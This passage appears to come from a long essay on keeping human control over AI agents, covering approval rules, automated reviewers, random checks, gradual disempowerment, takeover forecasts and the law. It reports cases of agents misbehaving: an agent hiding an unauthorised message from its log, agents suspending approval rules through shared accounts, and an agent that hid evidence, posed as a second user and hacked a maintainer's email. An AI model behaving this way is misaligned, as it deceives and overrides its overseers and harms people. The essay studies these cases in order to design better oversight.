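Some of these approvals relayed Manji's decisions and others were left to the agent, but nobody recorded which. Agents could also use the same account to suspend the approval rule, and had done so before October. Manji's remedy is to give agents their own accounts, count only people's approvals, and let only people change the rule. Separate accounts aren't enough if agents' approvals still count. Jing cites a similar warning that when agents can approve each other's requests, separation of duties becomes self-approval.

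The rule probably slowed the work. The median time from opening a change to merging it rose from 1 hour to almost 22 hours, although a backlog and other changes at the company also contributed. A shop with one owner can still separate proposing from approving, because the agent proposes changes and only the owner can approve them.

Auditing, like testing, needs records that the agent didn't write. In an example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), an agent sends an unauthorised message and leaves it out of its log, so the log looks the same as if the message had never been sent. A separate gateway that records everything passing through it would reveal the message. Records can also be lost by accident. When eight programs wrote to Jing's log at once, 31 percent of the entries were lost, and Jing stopped the losses by making the programs take turns.

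### Automated review and random checks

Chan and colleagues define an "oversight layer" as a monitor that detects when an agent needs outside intervention, combined with a way for a person or another automated system to intervene. Unlike an identifier, an oversight layer is useful even if nobody else adopts one, so the tea shop's owner could start with it. In Anthropic's experiment with professional testers, an automated reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than the people did.

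Automated review requires money as well as attention. Jing used three models to judge proposed actions and spent an average of 22 cents on each decision. At that rate, reviewing all 576 of the shop agent's daily actions would cost about 127 dollars. The most expensive model cost about 400 times as much as the cheapest, so the owner could pay much less by choosing a cheaper one. Fixed rules can handle routine cases first, without model fees.

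Random checks cover the actions that neither the rules nor the reviewer refers to the owner. Suppose the owner checks six of the 576 actions each day, chosen by software the agent can't influence. A one-off mistake has about a 1 percent chance of being in the sample. If the agent makes the same mistake 20 times a day, the chance of the owner seeing it is about 19 percent on the first day and 77 percent within a week. Random checks are therefore much better at finding repeated mistakes than a single disastrous one, provided the owner recognises the mistake.

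### Who checks the automated reviewer?

Adding a second reviewer to check the first helps less if both make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models wrongly accept the same false claim. Applied to reviewers, it gives the chance that both miss a bad action:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

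Here p₁ and p₂ are the reviewers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, which is zero if the mistakes are unrelated. In the table, the first reviewer misses 10 percent of bad actions. The correlation of 0.36 is the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs of models from the same family, and 0.26 is their average for pairs from different families.

| Second reviewer | Correlation | Both miss |
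|---|---|---|
| Misses 10%, unrelated mistakes | 0 | 1.0% |
| Misses 10%, same family | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Misses 10%, different family | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Misses 5%, same family | 0.36 | 2.9% |

In this example, halving the second reviewer's miss rate helps more than choosing a reviewer from another model family. The study, which covered 15 openly available models, also found little benefit from mixing families. Shared mistakes fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent of false claims with one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, but rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so the owner would learn more by testing a pair than by checking who made the models. The study used fixed factual claims, so reviewers of live agents may behave differently.

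Other studies suggest that models' mistakes overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so the best reviewers may also be the most alike. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that a different kind of automated judge made mistakes in the same places as language models. Larger panels don't solve the problem. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading models together gave about as much independent information as two votes.

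Monitoring may also get harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports this trend in frontier models.

The owner can find some of the mistakes that two reviewers share by checking their answers for contradictions. For example, the owner could ask each reviewer, in separate questions, whether a refund is within the rules and whether it breaks them. If both reviewers answer yes to both questions, they share at least one mistake, and the owner can tell without knowing the right answer. In written answers, this kind of check caught 30 to 78 percent of shared errors. It can't catch errors that both reviewers make consistently, and it catches the fewest in models trained to be consistent.

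The last check must therefore use evidence that doesn't come from a model. A fixed rule against selling below cost doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of a request. The owner can also plant known bad actions to test the reviewer, or compare its verdicts with bank records and customer complaints. Both of Manji's engineers found their own reviews most useful when they tested a change against external evidence, such as real data, and least useful when they only read the code or repeated the automated tests.

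### Earning more autonomy

The owner could approve most of the agent's actions at first and relax the rules as evidence of its safety builds up. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes four stages, by analogy with self-driving cars. People first make decisions with an agent's help, then share decisions with it, then review its independent work within a restricted setting, and finally govern it only through general policies. Moving to each new stage requires evidence that the agent is safe and predictable.

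Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify how much autonomy an agent may have. The developer submits a working agent and a written case that it won't exceed a certain level of autonomy, and the body tests that claim privately. One possible test starts with no human help and adds more help each round until the agent succeeds. This shows how much human involvement the agent needs, but can take five rounds. The certificate covers only the tested model, tools and setting, so a new tool could require a new certificate.

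Renewing a certificate after every change would be impractical for an agent that edits its own instructions five times a day. Certification suits agents whose instructions only people can change. The certified level is also a poor guide to how carefully anyone reviews the agent's actions before approving them. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that makes money after someone approves with a single tap poses much the same risk as one that doesn't ask for approval.

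Nobody has yet tested these certificates, and an older scheme shows how they could mislead people. The company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Chan and colleagues cite a study that found certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

Some working systems already have levels of autonomy. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, has three. At the first, agents only suggest changes; at the second, they need approval for riskier steps; and at the third, they act alone. At the second level, which is the default, agents can edit the user's project freely but have to ask before writing elsewhere, because such a write could change their own permissions. This shows that people can use such a scheme in practice, but not that agents can safely earn promotion to a higher level.

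A clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. After an agent handles 60 refunds without a mistake, its owner can be 95 percent confident only that it gets fewer than about 5 percent wrong. The record is also little help in predicting how the agent will handle larger refunds or behave after a model update.

An arrangement like this must also be able to reduce autonomy. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains how AISI did this with its own tests after agents acted against real people during a cyber evaluation. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned the evaluations, then resumed most of them.

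### A design for the tea shop

The owner can combine all five arrangements, but would probably need a programmer to set them up. The agent gets its own accounts with the website host, email service and suppliers. Each sub-agent shares the main agent's budget and gets a key that expires every morning and carries only the permissions its task needs. The owner approves requests with a fingerprint on a phone, through an account no agent can use. The card company, payment processor and website host keep the records.

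| Power | What the agent does alone | What software refuses | What waits for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory file | Saves notes about suppliers, customers and stock | Treating a note as permission | New standing rules, at most four a day |
| Spending | Buys from listed suppliers, up to 50 dollars each; refunds up to 30 dollars, once a month per customer | More than 200 dollars of purchases a day, or 600 before the owner renews the budget; more than 90 dollars of automatic refunds a day | New suppliers, larger purchases and larger or repeat refunds |
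| Live website | Changes text, photos and prices by up to 10 percent, after tests and automated review | Prices below cost, and edits that skip the tests | Larger price changes, and anything that affects checkout or postage |
| Own instructions | Suggests changes | Any edit by the agent | One batch a week, after tests on a copy of the shop |

Under these rules, software would have stopped Friday's sale of tea at five dollars below cost, and the plan to ship heavy teapots for free would have waited for the owner's approval. The software measures the 10 percent limit from the last price the owner approved, because seven daily rises of 10 percent would nearly double a price. The agent can email only suppliers and the address on a customer's order. The 600-dollar budget limits the agent's purchases while the owner is ill or on holiday.

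The owner can give the agent more independence slowly. Once they have reviewed 60 refunds between 30 and 40 dollars and found none they would refuse, they could raise the automatic limit to 40 dollars. At four reviews a day, the reviews would take at least 15 days. The 90-dollar daily total would stay the same, and a model update would return the automatic limit to 30 dollars until the agent had passed new tests.

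### Twenty minutes a day

The table assumes a fairly ordinary day at the shop.

| Task | Number | Time each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger or repeat refunds | 4 | 1 minute | 4 minutes |
| New suppliers or larger purchases | 1 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Changes to checkout, postage or prices | 2 | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Proposed standing rules | 4 | 30 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Random checks | 6 | 30 seconds | 3 minutes |
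| Comparing the day's totals with outside records | 1 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Time left for instruction changes or problems | – | – | 3 minutes |

The owner makes 11 decisions about the agent's requests, less than 2 percent of its 576 actions. Each request has to include the facts the owner needs. For example, a refund request shows the customer's earlier refunds, taken from the payment company's records.

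If the owner doesn't answer in time, the request counts as refused, as in Jing's system. This protects the shop's money but keeps some customers waiting. If refund requests doubled to eight a day, reading them would take four more minutes, which is more than the time left over. The owner would then do better to change the refund rule than to spend half as long on each request.

### What the design would miss

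The note "shop refunds postage" can't authorise a large refund, but it could still cost the shop money because a six-dollar postage refund is under the automatic limit. Undeserved refunds of 15 dollars a day would look normal in the daily totals and add up to 450 dollars over 30 days. The owner would probably notice only if a random check included one and they looked up the order.

The price rule depends on an accurate list of costs. If a supplier raises its prices and nobody updates the list, the software can let the agent sell below cost. The agent can also keep choosing the worse of two listed suppliers without breaking any rule.

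Some harms fall on people whose complaints don't appear in the owner's records. For example, a sub-agent that checks prices too often could slow down a rival's website. An identifier that led back to the shop would give the rival somebody to contact, but only if the rival's website could read it.

What the agent says is harder to limit than what it spends. The agent could promise a customer delivery before a birthday. The random checks would have about a 1 percent chance of including that email, and the customer would already have read it by then. The agent could also claim on the website that a herbal tea cures insomnia. The price tests would not detect this, and a reviewer trained on the same kind of advertising might find nothing wrong. The owner could require approval for all health claims, but only after realizing that the agent might make them.

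## What pushes people to keep control or give it up?

The tea shop's new design keeps the owner in control only while the owner keeps using it. Even if every safeguard works, the owner can raise the limits one by one, each time for a sensible reason, until the agent decides almost everything.

### The cost of checking and the cost of waiting

If the owner's time is worth $20 an hour and the shop takes 240 orders a day, twenty minutes of daily supervision costs about 3 cents per order. Reading all 576 of the agent's daily actions, at half a minute each, would take 4.8 hours and cost 40 cents per order. A rival that skipped the checks could easily undercut a shop that reads every action, but a 3-cent difference is too small to determine which shop survives.

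Waiting for human approval can push owners to give up control. If an owner checks requests once a day, a request that arrives at a random time waits 12 hours on average, while a rival's agent can answer in seconds. A customer owed a 35-dollar refund will probably prefer the rival. Software companies face the same choice between control and speed, and Bashi AI's approval rule probably slowed its work.

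Some agents have to act immediately. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that a driverless car has only a fraction of a second to avoid an accident, which leaves no time to consult anyone. People can control such an agent only through what they decide beforehand.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect competition to push whole industries toward less human oversight. As AI makes better and faster decisions, companies that insist on strict oversight may become uncompetitive. Employment rules also favour agents, because an employer who hires a person must respect minimum wages and safety standards and pay social contributions, while an agent brings few such costs.

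Companies' restraint can be short-lived. In February 2025, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues wrote in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that could buy things on their own, because one could drain a bank account. Google announced its payment protocol for agents seven months later, and Mastercard launched its virtual card for them a year after that. The companies had built better limits in the meantime, so the change wasn't simply reckless.

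### When nobody can take over

The tea shop's owner can stop the agent at any time, but doing so would mean closing the shop. The agent performs 576 actions a day, which would take 9.6 hours by hand at a minute each, and the owner has another job.

The income lost during a shutdown affects when it makes sense to press the stop button. Suppose a shop earns 150 dollars a day and its owner suspects that the agent is giving away 15 dollars a day in undeserved refunds. Closing for two days to investigate would cost 300 dollars, as much as 20 days of the bad refunds. A sensible owner might leave the agent running because the stop button, though it works, has become too expensive to use for small problems.

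Dependence also grows before the agent can do the whole job. Kulveit and colleagues describe companies and workers who stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over. Fewer people then have the skill, which makes handing the work to AI more necessary. If the shop's owner never learns how to order from the suppliers, even an adequate agent becomes hard to replace.

The owner can slow this down by making partial stops possible. If the shop can keep selling while the agent's refunds and purchases are switched off, it loses much less during an investigation. The owner could also run the shop by hand for one quiet day a month to find out which jobs nobody knows how to do any more. A bank or a hospital could do the same in one department, but probably not everywhere at once.

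### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning from single businesses to economies, governments and cultures. They argue that people could lose control of all three without any AI seizing power, in six steps:

1. These systems broadly give people what they want today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human work and thought to function.
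3. If AI does more of the work and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue that reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect each other. Money can buy political influence, for instance, which can bring in more money.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, humans could lose the power to command resources or influence events, perhaps permanently.

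Companies need people as workers and as customers. Wages have made up about 60 percent of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Governments need people too. A government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens productive, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less answerable to their citizens, as a sign of what happens when governments need their citizens less.

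Fixing a problem in one system can shift it to another. For example, if AI takes most jobs, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then rely on the state for income, while the state would no longer rely on their taxes.

Each agent in this story may do exactly what its owner asks, so the tea shop's controls can't address the outcome the paper describes. A thousand shops with excellent controls could still stop needing employees. The history supports the first two steps fairly well, but the later ones are predictions, and the paper doesn't estimate how strong the pressures would have to be.

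### Objections

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, objects that people will still own the machines. If AIs earn no wages, all the income they produce goes to their human owners, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. On this view, AI would concentrate power in a few people but wouldn't take it from everyone. The leaders of a few governments and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers warning them of the danger, and would be few enough to reach an agreement. The notes include a guess that if AI is aligned, a future in which all humans lose power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

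*Also very rough response*, a comment in reply, says that this depends on what "aligned" means. The argument still works if "aligned" has its ordinary sense, that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of. It fails only if alignment means something much more ambitious, such as carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. The comment also expresses doubt that people could protect themselves by owning a share of everything, partly because an economy is difficult to index.

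The ownership objection, that the paper moves too quickly from "workers lose power" to "everyone loses power", seems right. But the two outcomes might feel much the same to someone who lives on wages and owns no shares.

The critical notes also argue that a slow problem leaves time to respond, with help from better AI. That is a good reason not to design every remedy now, but the argument is weaker for dependence, which gets harder to reverse the longer people wait.

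Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts like this one include feedback that makes things worse but almost none that slows them down, as if people would let disaster happen without fighting back. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. People can organise, resist a technology because they feel pushed into it, or adopt it at different speeds in different countries.

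This makes a smooth decline less likely, but it isn't very reassuring. Jedlička thinks that just expecting very advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the AI arrives.

### Should fully autonomous agents exist?

Mitchell and colleagues argue against developing fully autonomous AI agents. They rank AI systems in five levels, from those where the model's output has no effect on what the program does next to those where the model writes and runs new code. They compare benefits and risks for 14 values, including privacy, efficiency and truthfulness. Some benefits grow with autonomy, as when an agent that needs less guidance can help a disabled user with more tasks. But risks to safety, security and privacy also grow, and they find no clear benefit in taking the last step to full autonomy. They recommend partly autonomous agents that people can reliably override.

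The paper defines the last step in two ways. In its table of levels, it is any model that "creates & executes new code". That describes ordinary coding agents today, including those in a sandbox, so a ban would remove products that many programmers use every day. Elsewhere the paper defines it as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". A ban on that is easier to defend, because it would mostly require limits that hold whatever the model does.

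To show why people should stay involved, the paper cites a 1980 false alarm in which American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared several warning systems and found the mistake. They needed those other systems as well as their own judgement, because a person with only the faulty screen might have believed the alarm.

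One argument for giving agents more autonomy is that they can discover things by acting that nobody would have told them to try. Chai and Railton note that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, got better as its developers removed human input. But AlphaZero could lose games without harming anyone, whereas a shop's agent that experiments with refunds is risking the owner's money.

Keeping humans in control can also cause harm. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) criticises resistance to self-driving cars, arguing that they are safer than human drivers. If that is so, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths. The critical notes on gradual disempowerment go further, arguing that withholding control from an aligned AI could be "a grave mistake" because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent.

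That argument depends heavily on the agent being "aligned". A driverless car does one kind of job, and people can check its accident record to see whether it drives more safely than they do. An agent that handles refunds this month and writes health claims the next has no such record, and agents still overstep often enough in tests to make the assumption unsafe.

### Will institutions set the pace?

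Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast AI transforms society will depend on how fast people and organisations change. Even if AI designs a drug in a day, clinical trials still take years. They also doubt that AI will soon conduct AI research on its own. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that frontier agents produced.

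This view leaves more time to keep control than either the least or the most worrying forecasts, but institutions may not use that time well. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet, and expected people and organisations to remain largely in control. The November essay stresses that institutions need serious reform and calls for much more work on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm when alignment and other defences fail.

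Institutions change much more slowly in some fields than in others. Anthropic could make automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on many plans by changing a setting, but a hospital can't replace a clinical trial that way. Programmers may therefore hand over decisions years before doctors do, and the institutional constraints that Kapoor and colleagues describe will slow the handover least in the fields where agents are already most capable.

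Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human ratings, warned in lectures in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the definition of a takeover: AI systems pursue their own goals and make the important decisions, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the American military.

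Christiano has given several probabilities, which refer to different things.

| Event | Chance | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover within three years | "Something like a coin flip" | Development continues as fast as possible |
| AI takeover in the next year | About 10% | – |
| AI powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year | 1 in 3 | Nobody slows development |

The second figure comes from *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), and the third from *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). If the first two figures are based on the same pace, a 10 percent risk in the first year leaves about 44 percent for the following two, or roughly a quarter in each. So Christiano expects the danger to grow rapidly. These figures are an expert's judgements, with no calculation that others could check. Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI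 Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen. He wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft.

One of Christiano's examples, an AISI evaluation described in Field (2026), *'Sock puppets'*, shows what an agent might do to a human who stands in its way. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, and when the software's maintainer got in its way, it hid evidence, created a second identity that posed as a user to argue for the code, and hacked the maintainer's email. An approval step relies on the agent waiting for an answer, but this agent tried to influence the answer.

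Christiano fears the same thing on a larger scale. According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), an AI that resisted a shutdown could recruit human allies and leave the public unsure whether the problem was the AI, the technology companies or a government abusing its power.

Christiano and Kapoor's group therefore disagree about both timing and whether slow institutions help people. Slowness gives people time if nobody is fighting the institutions, but it helps a capable AI that is working against them. Neither side has direct evidence about AI that capable. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test repeatedly whether agents can do open-ended research, which would help settle how soon such a system might appear.

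### What the law requires so far

Governments must choose between acting early, which may entrench rules that don't work, and waiting for proof, which leaves people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Much of the law on agents is voluntary or not yet in force.

| Measure | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Require effective human oversight of high-risk AI | Starts on December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
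| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Ask organisations to limit risks, keep people accountable and set approval points | Voluntary, published in January 2026 |
| US standards work on agents | Develop common standards for security and identity | Under way; voluntary |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Hold the company responsible for the Hugging Face attack | Filed on November 16, 2026 |

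Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can do more than click "allow". Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

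These duties cover uses such as screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. The tea shop's agent would mostly fall outside them, no matter how many refunds it issued. But it could become a high-risk system if the owner asked it to sort job applications.

The duties were to start in August 2026 for most of these uses. The European Parliament (2026) voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, for a delay so that the necessary standards and support would be ready first. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms the new date. Cooley's *digital ai omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that the change took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline.

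Competition played a part here too. Raposo (2026) notes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that supporters of the delay spoke of "protecting Europe's competitiveness". Raposo believes the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the EU postponed the requirements without fixing this. People who consider the oversight duties essential also have reason to be unhappy, since companies now have 16 more months to build products and habits without them.

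Singapore's framework is specifically for agents. Under it, organisations should decide which actions need a person's approval and check that the approval process still works. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the government's standards agency, began a programme on agent standards in February 2026. Standards like these can matter even without fines, because a large customer may refuse to buy an agent that doesn't meet them.

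### Making developers pay

Unlike a duty to supervise, liability lets a company choose its own precautions and makes it pay for the damage if they fail. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $1 million a year and removes a 2 percent yearly chance of $100 million in damage to outsiders. The safeguard prevents an expected $2 million in damage a year. A developer liable for that damage would save money on average by installing it, while one who isn't liable would have a financial reason to leave it out.

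The draft SAFE AI Act would move more of that cost to developers. This could help someone like the tea shop's rival, whose website an agent had overloaded, because the rival never agreed to deal with the agent and so has no contract to rely on. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, but that it has only one Republican backer and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

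California is suing OpenAI under existing law. The state claims that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). On-call staff at OpenAI saw an earlier alert and let the tests continue, so the presence of human supervisors may be part of the case against the company.

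Even a successful lawsuit comes after the damage. Liability also deters a company only from harms it could afford to pay for. It can encourage a developer to protect a customer's database, but if a developer caused the takeover Christiano describes, no court would be left to hold it liable.

### A real overseer or someone to blame?

A duty to appoint a human overseer can produce very different amounts of control. Suppose a company uses an agent to screen job applicants. The agent rejects 600 a day, 30 of them wrongly, and one employee has eight hours a day to review the rejections. The employee has the training, authority and stop button the law requires.

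| Arrangement | Time per case | Wrong rejections the employee sees | Wrong rejections corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 600 | 48 seconds | 30 | About 4 |
| Review 60 that other checks mark as doubtful | 8 minutes | 24 | About 19 |

The first row uses the 13.6 percent catch rate from Anthropic's experiment with testers. The second is based on the assumptions that the checks find 24 of the wrong rejections and that the employee, with more time, corrects 80 percent of those. Real rates for hiring could be quite different. But the same person with the same legal powers could correct several times as many mistakes, depending on how the employer arranges the work.

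In the first arrangement, 26 people a day lose a chance at a job because of decisions that a human appears to have checked. If one of them complains, the employer can point to the employee who approved the rejection. That employee takes the blame, and the system around them stays the same. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car built to absorb a crash.

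A fair overseer duty would therefore have to cover the employer's conduct, including how many cases it assigns per hour and whether it penalizes employees for being slow when they overrule the agent too often. Article 14's requirement of "effective" oversight and Article 26's requirement of support give regulators some room to ask about this once the rules apply.

They could also ask employers for the results of canary tests. If an employer planted 20 applications from clearly qualified people among the rejections and the employee caught only three, the employer could no longer plausibly blame whoever was on duty.
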